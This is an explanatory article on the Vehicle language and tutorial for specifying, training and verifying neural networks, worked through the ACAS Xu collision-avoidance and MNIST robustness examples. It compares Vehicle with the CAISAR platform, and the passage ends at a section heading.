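# The Vehicle tutorial and its worked examples: teaching people to specify and verify neural networks

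## What Vehicle is and how its tutorial is organised

Vehicle is a programming language for stating exactly what a neural network must do. Its accompanying software uses these statements to train and check networks. Matthew Daggitt, now at the University of Western Australia, develops Vehicle with colleagues at several British universities. The group teaches it through a free online tutorial, a reference manual and a repository of exercises, which they first presented at a workshop in Paris in July 2023.

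### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers, and it is made of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The tutorial's opening chapter, *Introduction*, lists three reasons these functions are difficult to verify: they come from data rather than from a programmer, they can be very large, and people can attach little meaning to them.

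A network with a single neuron can show why testing is not enough. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) uses one that should compute the logical "and", answering 1 if its inputs A and B are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. The paper gives −0.9 + 0.5A + 0.5B as a suitable solution, with the neuron answering 1 whenever the total is zero or more. The neuron passes all four possible tests, because inputs of 1 and 1 give a total of 0.1 and the other three totals are negative.

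Suppose the inputs can be slightly off, and the neuron should still answer 1 whenever A and B both exceed 0.7. When both are 0.75, the total is −0.15, so the neuron answers 0. None of the four tests included inputs like these, and adding more tests could not prove that a neuron meets this requirement, because infinitely many pairs of numbers lie above 0.7.

A proof can settle it. Komendantskaya and colleagues also print the weights that their own training program found, roughly −0.184 + 0.194A + 0.195B. Both weights are positive, so raising either input can only raise the total. The lowest total in the region is therefore at its corner, where A and B are both 0.7, and there it comes to about 0.088. That is above zero, so this neuron answers 1 for every pair in the region. (Taken as printed, the same weights make a poor "and": with A at 1 and B at 0 the total is about 0.010, and the neuron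 answers 1. A proof covers the property that somebody wrote down and no other.)

A specification is a precise logical statement of what a network must do, such as "answer 1 whenever both inputs exceed 0.7". A verifier is a program that decides whether a trained network meets a specification for every input in a region. The tutorial uses a verifier called Marabou, which takes a query, or set of constraints, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. For the single neuron, the constraints would be that A and B exceed 0.7 and that the total is below zero. Any input that satisfies them breaks the specification, so it is called a counterexample. If there is none, the network meets the specification. Real networks have far too many neurons for the corner argument to work, and verifiers like Marabou have to split the problem into many cases.

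The other tool in the tutorial is Agda, an interactive theorem prover, which is software that checks each step of a mathematical proof a person writes. Theorem provers can handle models of almost anything, including a car on a windy road, but they work poorly with neural networks. When Komendantskaya and colleagues tried to compute the output of a one-neuron network in the prover Coq (now called Rocq), it returned a few hundred lines of unevaluated code.

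### One specification, three uses

Vehicle is a front end to these tools. A user writes one specification in the Vehicle language, and Vehicle translates it into a different form for each of three jobs.

For training, Vehicle produces a loss function, a formula whose value measures how far the network is from meeting the specification. Training programs adjust the network to lower such values, so it can learn to fit its data and meet the specification at the same time. However, Flinkow (2024) warned a class at Heriot-Watt in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, "Training with constraints does not guarantee their satisfaction!"

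For verification, Vehicle translates the same specification into queries for Marabou. A one-line requirement on a car's controller becomes two queries of five inequalities each, written in rescaled variables that are no longer recognisable as positions or speeds. Daggitt (2026) shows them on a slide in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* and says of such queries that "nobody wants to write these by hand".

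Once the network has passed verification, Vehicle can export the specification as code for a theorem prover, where a person can use the verified property as an established fact in a longer proof about the whole system.

The case for this design goes back to the workshop paper that accompanied the first live session. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2023), in *The Vehicle Tutorial*, set out four requirements for verifying real systems that contain networks:

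1. People should write the specification once, and it should then work automatically with both training and verification tools.
2. It should not depend on any particular platform for training or running networks.
3. It should be able to describe the problem space, the quantities people reason about, such as metres and radians. Most verifiers accept only the input space, the rescaled and unitless numbers that the network receives.
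4. After verification, people should be able to export it to a general theorem prover and build on it in proofs about the larger system.

The tutorial calls the mismatch behind the third requirement the "embedding gap". Learners meet it as soon as the tutorial introduces aircraft distances and angles.

Daggitt argues that Vehicle needs its own language, even though theorem provers already have rich ones, partly because provers can't handle the size of the problems. By his count, even small networks have tens of millions of parameters, and writing one down can crash a prover. A specification about images can contain millions of variables, which provers are too slow to translate. He also argues that anything built inside one prover would serve only that prover, and that machine-learning practitioners, who would benefit from the training side, are unlikely to want to work in one. Daggitt is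 a developer defending his own design, but the trouble with Coq in 2019 also supports his argument.

### Chapters, manual and exercises

The tutorial has five chapters.

| Chapter | What it teaches | Software needed | Graded exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What network verification is, its history and its open problems | Vehicle, Marabou | None |
| 2 | The language and its commands, through the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks | Vehicle, Marabou | 4 |
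| 3 | Robustness of image classifiers, with more of the language | Vehicle, Marabou | 8 |
| 4 | Turning a specification into a loss function for training | Adds PyTorch or TensorFlow | None |
| 5 | Exporting a verified specification to Agda, for a car controller | Adds Agda | None |

The first chapter lists five research challenges: finding properties worth verifying, the limits of verifiers, training networks to meet a property, languages for writing properties, and fitting network proofs into proofs about larger systems. The tutorial addresses the last three. Learners use Marabou many times but don't study how it searches, and they get only a little practice at deciding what properties a network should satisfy.

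Most of that practice comes from the exercises. Their repository supplies trained networks in ONNX, a common file format for networks, data in a simple format called IDX and, where appropriate, half-finished specifications for the learner to complete. Most exercises have model answers. Each exercise is marked with one star for easy, two for moderate or three for hard. Of the twelve in the current web text, five are easy, five are moderate and two are hard.

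In the easy exercises, the learner mostly reruns or slightly alters the chapter's code. The hard exercise in the chapter on ACAS Xu provides test data and a network trained on the Iris data set, a well-known table of flower measurements, but no specification. The learner has to study the data, think of some "obvious properties" that any sensible flower classifier should have, write them in Vehicle, and find out whether the network has them. The hard exercise in the third chapter, *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, is a complete experiment on pictures of clothing, from training through to verification.

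The graded exercises stop after that. Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* and *Exporting to Agda* consist of explanation and worked code, so readers get the least practice on the hardest material. Outdated chapter numbers can also confuse readers. The robustness chapter refers to ACAS Xu as Chapter 1 and to training as Chapter 3, which are now Chapters 2 and 4.

Daggitt and Wen Kokke wrote the manual, which documents the details of the language, the commands and the connections to other tools. Daggitt, Kokke and Ekaterina Komendantskaya wrote the tutorial's text. The exercise repository has nine credited authors: those three, Robert Atkey, Luca Arnaboldi, Natalia Slusarz, Marco Casadio, Ben Coke and Jeonghyeon Lee. Coke and Lee created some of the additional exercises as part of their master's dissertations at Heriot-Watt. All nine are also credited on the 2023 workshop paper, so the tutorial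 is better described as joint work than as Daggitt's.

### Who has taught with it

The student-written exercises continue an effort to teach verification that began at Heriot-Watt several years earlier. In 2019 Komendantskaya and colleagues complained of a "noticeable shortage of accessible tools, methods and teaching materials" for bringing verification into AI degrees. Universities did not routinely teach verification to AI students, yet a growing number of those students wanted to write dissertations on it. Heriot-Watt's Lab for AI and Verification opened to support them with seminars and reading groups.

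The lab's experience with existing tools was mixed. Students already knew Python, and from it they could call Z3, a general-purpose automatic solver. But Z3 had no access to the network, so it could only generate points to try on it, and someone then had to prove with pen and paper that those points covered the region. The link was also fragile, and asking for ten decimal places instead of twenty made the example program fail. Coq allowed direct statements about a network, but students had to learn an unfamiliar language and a good deal of logic. Komendantskaya and colleagues saw more promise in F*, a Microsoft language that combines typed programming with Z3.

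Vehicle still puts a typed language in front of an automatic solver, and it is easier to start using. The first three chapters need only two installation commands. Agda, which is no easier for a Python programmer than Coq was, doesn't appear until the fifth.

On the tutorial's home page, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues list three live courses, all held in 2023. The first took place on 18 July at FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Its audience already knew how network verification works, so the presenters adapted the course. They explained the introduction and the language in detail, left robustness, which was already familiar, for a practical session, and covered training and Agda in a live demonstration.

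On 23 August Komendantskaya and Arnaboldi taught a morning session, *Neural Network Verification with Vehicle*, at the VETSS summer school at the University of Surrey. A recording is on YouTube. The last of the three, *Vehicle*, by Komendantskaya, Daggitt and Kokke (2023), filled two 90-minute slots in Seattle on 8 September at ICFP, the main conference on functional programming. Its announcement put more weight on Vehicle as a functional language with a type system, which would interest that audience.

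There is less evidence of later teaching. In his June 2026 slides, Daggitt says that advanced verification courses at the University of Edinburgh use Vehicle, but he gives no course names, dates or student numbers. On the same slide he lists 22 contributors from seven universities, and two industrial users: an oil-services company's research division in Cambridge and the theorem-proving company Imandra. Grant Passmore of Imandra is also one of Daggitt's co-authors, so the company is not fully an outside adopter.

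Heriot-Watt's course on dependable AI for robotics, which Komendantskaya leads, would be a natural place to teach the tutorial. The syllabus, Heriot-Watt University's *F21ZK*, includes property-driven training and practice with the verifiers Marabou and Alpha-Beta-Crown. The 2024–25 course page, Heriot-Watt University's *F21ZK Dependable and Deployable Artificial Intelligence for Robotics 1*, adds automated ways to connect the verification of a network with that of the overall system. This is very close to a description of Vehicle, but neither source mentions it by name. Flinkow's guest lecture in September 2024 accompanied the fourth lab, whose code implements property-driven training directly in PyTorch. Other labs may use Vehicle, but this is unconfirmed.

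No one seems to have measured what learners gain from the tutorial. On the home page, its makers thank attendees for their feedback but report no results. There are no published attendance figures, completion rates, or tests before and after a course. The tutorial may well teach effectively, but the case for that rests on its design and on its makers' repeated invitations to present the tool.

### How current the materials are

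Vehicle has changed a lot since the live courses. Read the Docs, which hosts the manual, lists version 0.8.0, dated 17 July 2023, the day before the Paris workshop, and version 0.25.1, dated 3 June 2026, with 21 versions in between. Anyone following the Surrey recording with a fresh installation is likely to find some differences.

The tutorial is only partly up to date with Vehicle. In 2023 Vehicle produced loss functions only for TensorFlow, and the training chapter now has working code for PyTorch as well. The introduction, however, still gives Agda as the only supported theorem prover. That was correct in May 2025, when *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) described support for Rocq as "on a branch soon to be merged". A year later, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) reported connections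 to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

Learners depend on the manual to use the four theorem provers, and it lags behind the research paper. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* lists Agda and Rocq as options for the export command, describes an Isabelle connection further down the page, and does not mention Imandra. The introduction is still accurate about verifiers, since the copy of the project's front page that Ecosyste.ms took in March 2026 lists only Marabou.

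The introduction lists gradient-based search for counterexamples as one use of the generated loss functions. This is a way to look for violations with little compute before calling a verifier. However, the 2023 workshop paper said that Vehicle did not offer such a search directly, and in June 2026 Daggitt still described it as "soon to be implemented".

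## Writing a first specification: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The tutorial's second chapter teaches the Vehicle language by building one specification from start to finish. The example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. The specification covers one dangerous situation, in which another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

### The 45 networks

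ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. The table covers only sampled situations, so software must interpolate between them, and MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that a poor interpolation scheme can cause collisions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype replacement made up of 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

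Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading, the drone's own speed and the intruder's speed. It returns five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Two more measurements, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for the time. The tutorial uses network 1_7, which is for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a time of 60 seconds.

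Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The tutorial formalises Property 3, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone.

### Property 3 in Vehicle

The specification starts with the types of the network's input and output (the comments in these extracts are added):

```
type Input  = Tensor Real [5]   -- five measurements
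type Output = Tensor Real [5]   -- five scores

@network
acasXu : Input -> Output
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, and `[5]` is its size. The `@network` declaration introduces a function from inputs to outputs without giving any weights. Users supply an ONNX file when they run Vehicle, so they can check any of the 45 networks against the same specification.

The chapter then names the positions in each tensor. After that, `x ! distanceToIntruder` means element 0 of the input `x`, and "directly ahead" takes two lines:

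```
directlyAhead x =
  1500  <= x ! distanceToIntruder <= 1800 and
  -0.06 <= x ! angleToIntruder    <= 0.06
```

The intruder must be 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of the drone's heading. "Moving towards" limits the other three inputs:

```
movingTowards x =
  x ! intruderHeading >= 3.10 and   -- radians
  x ! speed           >= 980  and   -- feet per second
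  x ! intruderSpeed   >= 960        -- feet per second
```

A heading of π radians would mean that the two aircraft point in exactly opposite directions, so 3.10 is nearly head-on. The next definition states what it means for advisory `i` to win:

```
minimalScore i x = forall j .
  i != j => normAcasXu x ! i < normAcasXu x ! j
```

For every output `j` other than `i`, the score of `i` must be lower. The function `normAcasXu` rescales the measurements and then applies the network. The property itself is now short:

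```
property3 = forall x .
  validInput x and directlyAhead x and  -- the situation
  movingTowards x =>
  not (minimalScore clearOfConflict x)  -- the requirement
```

These definitions use `forall` over both finite and infinite sets. In `minimalScore`, `j` has only five possible values, so Vehicle can write out every case. `validInput` also uses a finite `forall`, to require that each of the five measurements lies between a minimum and a maximum. In `property3`, `x` stands for any tensor of five real numbers. There are infinitely many of those, so checking this `forall` requires a verifier.

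### Translating feet and radians

The network receives rescaled numbers, not feet or radians. Vehicle deals with this embedding gap by including the rescaling in the specification:

```
normalise x = foreach i .
  (x ! i - meanScalingValues ! i)
    / (maximumInputValues ! i - minimumInputValues ! i)
```

For each measurement, the function subtracts a central value and divides by the width of the range. A distance of 1,799.99 feet becomes (1,799.99 − 19,791.091) / 60,261, or about −0.299.

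Learners never have to write −0.299 themselves. By contrast, *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the similar French platform CAISAR, sets the distance limits at about −0.3035 and −0.2986, each printed to 64 decimal places. An aviation engineer can check "1500 to 1800" at a glance, but not those decimals. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) likewise explains that users can transform variables before they reach the network so that the constraints stay in real-world units.

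### From a property to a query

Marabou looks for violations, so Vehicle negates the property before passing it on. Property 3 requires that no input in the region give "clear of conflict" the lowest score, so Vehicle has Marabou search for an input that does. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that users of VNN-LIB, the standard query language for network verifiers, have to do this negation by hand.

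If y0 is the score for "clear of conflict" and y1 to y4 are the other scores, a violation must satisfy the limits on the five measurements and also

y0 < y1, y0 < y2, y0 < y3 and y0 < y4.

All of these must hold together, so they fit in one query. A property that required "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score would need four queries, because it would fail if y1, y2, y3 *or* y4 were as low as y0, and each alternative would need its own query. The robustness check on images needs nine queries for the same reason.

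Before calling Marabou, Vehicle also rewrites the limits in terms of the network's rescaled inputs. This step is easier to follow by hand in the smaller car example. When Marabou finds a violating input, Vehicle converts it back to the original units, as Komendantskaya and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper on the embedding gap.

### The counterexample for network 1_7

The tutorial runs the specification on network 1_7, and Vehicle reports that Property 3 fails. This table compares the printed counterexample with the property's limits. The last column shows the result of applying the tutorial's `normalise` function to each value.

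| Measurement | Property 3 requires | Counterexample | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,799.98867 | −0.298553 |
| Angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.05695 | 0.009064 |
| Intruder's heading | at least 3.10 | 3.0999973 | 0.493380 |
| Own speed | at least 980 | 980 | 0.275 |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 | 960 | 0.3 |

Katz and colleagues never expected this network to have Property 3, though Vehicle's result looks like a dangerous fault. They tested the property on every network except 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9, and it held for all 42. The tutorial doesn't mention that they excluded those three.

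Katz and colleagues don't explain it either, but a plausible reason is that the three excluded networks are for aircraft that will keep their vertical separation for at least another 60 seconds. At the speeds in the counterexample, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second and pass above or below each other in under a second, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice. Katz and colleagues also found that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which for these three was "clear of conflict". Neither point explains why the cutoff falls where it does, since the property held for network 1_6, where the time is 40 seconds.

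The tutorial's range for the drone's speed, 0 to 1,200, is also a problem. It leads `normalise` to divide by 1,200, but MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives a range of 100 to 1,200 and a divisor of 1,100 for the rescaled networks in the field's annual competition. CAISAR also uses 1,100 in a later version of its own example. The tutorial's central value of 650 is halfway between 100 and 1,200, which also suggests a minimum of 100.

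If the tutorial's network files follow this convention, as its other constants suggest, 980 feet per second should become 0.3. The tutorial's function turns it into 0.275, which corresponds to 952.5 feet per second under the convention, too slow for Property 3 to apply. The query would also miss speeds above about 1,154 feet per second. Network 1_7 may still violate the property at some other input, but this counterexample doesn't show it. Changing the minimum speed from 0 to 100 would correct the scaling.

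### Exact numbers and computer numbers

The heading in the counterexample is wrong too, by a much smaller amount. Property 3 requires a heading of at least 3.10, but the printed value is 3.0999973. If we take that value literally, the input is outside the region, so it can't be a counterexample.

The rescaled limit for the heading is 0.4933804, while the table has 0.493380. The rescaled upper limit for the distance is −0.2985528, while the table has −0.298553. Rounding to six decimal places would explain both differences, but the tutorial does not give a cause.

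Vehicle's language treats every number as an exact real number, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. Komendantskaya and colleagues describe this mismatch as an open problem that can make verifiers' results unsound. The verifier in *Reluplex* also used floating point, for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots (rearrangements of the equations) and rebuilt the equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but said this did not guarantee correct results.

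Missed violations are a more serious risk than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but if rounding makes a verifier miss a real violation, there is no input to test. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) makes this risk explicit but does not remove it. In its version of the query language, a user who wants exact-number reasoning must declare the network's variables as `real`, and so acknowledges that the answer may not hold for the network as it runs.

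### What Vehicle checks, and what it can't

Vehicle checks types before it calls a verifier. If a learner changes `distanceToIntruder` from 0 to 5, Vehicle rejects the specification, because a five-element tensor has positions 0 to 4. It also rejects a list of minimum values with only four entries.

The tutorial overstates what these checks do when it says they make it "impossible to mess up indexing into vectors". A specification that swapped the positions of the two speeds would still type-check, since 3 and 4 are both valid indices. So would one with the wrong minimum speed, or a threshold of 98 instead of 980. The type checker would also accept a specification that left out the rescaling, because the chapter defines `UnnormalisedInput` as another name for `Input`, which makes them the same type.

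Units are another example. The chapter's comments say that distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, but Katz and colleagues give feet and feet per second. At 980 metres per second, a drone would be flying at nearly three times the speed of sound. The comments don't affect the result, because the tutorial copies the original thresholds without converting them. But if a learner trusted the comments and added a new limit in metres, the limit would be wrong by a factor of about 3.3, and Vehicle would accept it.

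Vehicle detects specifications that Marabou can't handle. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, in which fixed numbers multiply the variables and the results are added. Suppose a learner wants "directly ahead" to mean within 100 feet of the drone's path. For small angles, the intruder's sideways distance from that path is roughly its distance from the drone times its angle. This multiplies two inputs, so the constraint isn't linear. Marabou also can't handle a property that mixes "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every intruder position there is a safe speed".

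In both cases Vehicle stops with an error. Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so the message has to show where the problem is. Komendantskaya and colleagues explain that Vehicle erases the types and runs the type checker again with rules that track whether each expression is linear. The second check produces a proof of why the specification is non-linear, and Vehicle turns that proof into the error message. A similar check handles mixed quantifiers.

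### The exercises

After an easy exercise that has them rerun the chapter's code, learners formalise Property 1, which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. They learn to handle the embedding gap on the output side, since the network's scores are also rescaled. With the constants in CAISAR's later file, 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.518884) / 373.94992, or about 3.991.

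Learners who reuse the chapter's `normalise` function will run into the speed problem again, and it matters more here. Property 1 covers own speeds from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second. Under the standard scaling, their query would cover roughly 1,104 to 1,154, which includes only a sixth of the intended range.

They may also have to wait a long time for a result. Katz and colleagues needed more than four and a half days of computing time to prove Property 1 for 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. In CAISAR's tutorial, Marabou did not prove or disprove the property for network 1_1 within ten minutes, although another verifier, nnenum, proved it within the same limit.

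The next exercise, putting all ten properties in one file, gives learners practice in reusing definitions and writing more complicated logic. Property 6, for example, allows two separate ranges of angles and requires the network to advise "clear of conflict", so by the reasoning above it needs eight queries. Learners also have to match properties to networks, because Properties 5 to 10 each apply to only one. A failure still needs interpretation. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, but they decided the behaviour was acceptable.

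The hard exercise uses the Iris flower data. Learners write their own properties, so they have to choose realistic limits for each measurement. When Vehicle finds a counterexample, they have to judge whether the network or the property is wrong. The chapter could have used network 1_7 to teach that last skill.

### How CAISAR compares

CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA List, is the closest alternative to Vehicle. Its specifications are written in WhyML, an existing language for program verification. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAISAR can translate these specifications for nine verification tools, whereas Vehicle supports only Marabou. The results for Property 1 show why a choice of verifiers is useful.

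Vehicle has a stronger type system than CAISAR. It makes the length of an input part of the type, so type checking catches mistakes before verification starts, whereas CAISAR users state the length as a condition inside the property. CAISAR uses floating-point numbers, which is closer to how networks run, but Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that most verifiers still reason about exact real numbers.

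The two versions of Property 3 also differ slightly in meaning. Vehicle uses `<` to define the lowest score and CAISAR uses `≤`, so if "clear of conflict" ties for the lowest score, the property holds in Vehicle and fails in CAISAR.

Komendantskaya and colleagues say that CAISAR doesn't solve the embedding gap, while Alberti and colleagues say that it does. CAISAR's first ACAS Xu tutorial supports the criticism because its limits were converted by hand, but the later file doesn't, because it defines the rescaling as functions and states all ten properties in the original units.

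Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both CAISAR and Vehicle, say CAISAR connects to far more verifiers than Vehicle does and lets them work together. They say Vehicle's advantage is its link to Agda proofs about larger systems.

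## Image classifiers: checking robustness and training for it

The tutorial's third chapter moves from aircraft to pictures, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. A classifier takes the 784 pixel values and returns a score for each of the ten digits, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Nobody knows how to write limits on pixels that mean "this looks like a 7", the way an aviation engineer can write limits that mean "directly ahead". The chapter therefore checks a more modest property called robustness, which requires that small changes to a picture do not change the answer.

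### Why accurate classifiers fail on altered pictures

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem that small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Vehicle's robustness chapter illustrates this with a picture that a network classifies as 0 with high confidence. After someone adds a faint pattern to the picture, the network classifies it as 5, although a person still sees a 0.

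High accuracy on test pictures doesn't rule this out, because nobody wrote those digits to mislead a network. An attacker can also make many tiny changes add up. Suppose a neuron has 784 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the neuron's total can rise by as much as 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.3.

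Cordeiro and colleagues give robustness as an example of a property that networks cannot learn from data alone, because it concerns pictures that are not in the data.

### The MNIST specification

An epsilon-ball around a picture is the set of all pictures within distance epsilon of it. The chapter measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel, so the ball contains every picture in which no pixel's value differs from the original by more than epsilon. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

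The specification starts with the types, the network and what it means for a digit to win:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10      -- the digits 0 to 9

@network
classifier : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

advises x i = forall j .
  j != i => classifier x ! i > classifier x ! j
```

The next part defines robustness around one picture:

```
@parameter
epsilon : Real

boundedByEpsilon x = forall i j .
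  -epsilon <= x ! i ! j <= epsilon

robustAround image label = forall perturbation .
  let perturbedImage = image - perturbation in
  boundedByEpsilon perturbation and
  validImage perturbedImage =>
    advises perturbedImage label
```

`@parameter` lets the user set epsilon when running Vehicle, so the same file works for every radius. `validImage` keeps each altered pixel between 0 and 1. The label comes from the data set, not from the network's prediction, so an image the network already misclassifies will fail at any radius, even zero.

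Finally, the specification applies this definition to a whole data set:

```
@dataset
trainingImages : Vector Image n

@dataset
trainingLabels : Vector Label n

@property
robust : Vector Bool n
robust = foreach i .
  robustAround (trainingImages ! i) (trainingLabels ! i)
```

Vehicle works out `n`, the number of images, from the files. Both declarations use the same `n`, so the two files must have the same number of entries, but Vehicle would not detect labels in the wrong order.

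The last definition uses `foreach` because it returns a list with one verdict per picture. With `forall`, Vehicle would return a single verdict for the whole set, and one bad picture in 500 would make it false.

### Nine queries for each picture

As with ACAS Xu, each way to break the property needs its own query. A picture of a 7 needs nine, one for each other digit. Every query contains the limits on all 784 pixels and one comparison, such as "the score for 1 is at least the score for 7". Cordeiro and colleagues report that a robustness specification for one picture runs to a couple of thousand lines when written by hand in VNN-LIB.

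The chapter's sample run checks two pictures with epsilon set to 0.005. Vehicle completes nine queries for each and verifies both.

This radius is so small that each pixel can move by only one shade. Image files usually store 256 shades of grey, which are about 0.0039 apart. Even so, each pixel has at least two permitted shades, so the ball contains at least 2^784 different pictures, a number with 237 digits, and that is too many to test them all.

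### Larger changes, fewer proofs

The fourth chapter shows how verification results change as the radius grows. It uses Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format with ten classes such as "coat" and "sandal", and a network kept small so that Marabou can check it quickly. Vehicle's training chapter reports the results for 500 pictures at four increasing values of epsilon. Vehicle verified 413 pictures (82.6%) at the smallest value, 149 (29.8%) at the second, 19 (3.8%) at the third, and none at the largest.

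Some of the 87 failures at the smallest radius may occur because the network misclassifies the original pictures, not because it lacks robustness. The chapter does not give the network's accuracy. Misclassification can't explain the sharp rise in failures at larger radii, because the network's answers to the original pictures stay the same.

### Retraining on altered pictures

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each picture to the training data and gives them the original's label. According to the tutorial, the problem is that some copies may deserve a different label. If a picture lies close to the boundary between two classes, part of its ball lies on the other side. Balls around pictures with different labels can even overlap, and a copy from the overlap could receive either label.

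The same problem affects the specification itself. At an epsilon of 0.5, every pixel of every picture can reach the middle grey value of 0.5, so all the balls contain the same blank grey picture. The specification then requires the network to score 7 highest for that picture, but also 3, and so on, which no network can do.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) reports that data augmentation also worked poorly in practice. Small networks trained with it were less robust to attack than networks with ordinary training. A larger, 18-layer network did benefit, but less than from the other methods tested.

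Adversarial training searches the ball around each picture for the version with the highest loss, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss there. The Fast Gradient Sign Method is a quick way to search: it computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes repeated steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

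This protection can reduce accuracy. In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 85.1% on images of clothing and from 92.4% to 83.5% on images of German traffic signs.

### Four definitions of robustness

Casadio and colleagues found that researchers who trained networks "for robustness" were aiming at different properties, and they compared four of them. In the table, x̂ is the original picture, x is any picture in the ball around x̂, and f is the network.

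| Definition | Requirement for every x in the ball | Training that aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class has the highest score | Data augmentation |
| Standard robustness | f(x) is within δ of f(x̂) | Adversarial training, or a loss made from the property |
| Lipschitz robustness | The distance from f(x) to f(x̂) is at most L times the distance from x to x̂ | A loss made from the property, or limits on the weights |
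| Strong classification robustness | The true class has a probability of at least η, such as 0.52 | A loss made from the property |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ equal to εL. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability.

Standard and classification robustness can give different results. Suppose a network assigns a 51% probability to a badly written 7 being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the network's answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails even though the output has hardly moved. Classification robustness would still hold if the change raised the probability to 91%, which is a much larger shift in the output. Casadio and colleagues think standard robustness gives the better result in both cases.

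The tutorial objects to adversarial training on the grounds that it always aims at standard robustness, whereas the MNIST specification requires classification robustness. This objection seems too strong. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and adversarial training lowers this loss at the worst picture it can find. If the loss were below about 0.69 everywhere in the ball, the true class would always have a probability above one half, and classification robustness would follow. A better reason to look for another method is that adversarial training can't handle an arbitrary property, such as a rule about which mistakes are acceptable.

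The choice of property made a large difference when Casadio and colleagues used Marabou to check networks with 30 hidden neurons on 200 test pictures, with epsilon at 0.1. These are the shares of clothing pictures that passed:

| Property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
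| Standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training for the strictest property worked best, even though no network achieved it. The settings help explain the 100%, because with L at 10 and epsilon at 0.1, Lipschitz robustness limits the change in output to 1, while the standard property allowed a change of 10. Casadio and colleagues advise against both kinds of classification robustness because they can be contradictory near class boundaries. The tutorial still teaches classification robustness first, which is reasonable for beginners because it's the easiest to understand and epsilon is the only number to choose.

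### What Marabou can't check

Learners discover the verifier's limits when they try the other definitions as exercises. Vehicle can express all of them, but according to the chapter, Marabou allows only one occurrence of the network in a specification. Standard and Lipschitz robustness need two, f(x) and f(x̂). Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) also report in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* that they couldn't verify standard robustness for this reason. Casadio and colleagues did check it with Marabou, but they don't explain how. One way would be to run the network on the original picture first, since that picture is fixed, and put the ten outputs into the query as constants.

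Another exercise replaces the largest pixel change with Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Squares aren't linear, so Marabou can't accept this either.

Strong classification robustness fails for a different reason. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, but Flinkow and colleagues say Marabou's exact search does not support it, so they set a threshold for the raw score instead. But a raw score of 3 has no obvious meaning, and a network can pass by giving all ten classes high scores. Ruling that out would take ten queries per picture instead of one.

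### Turning a specification into a loss

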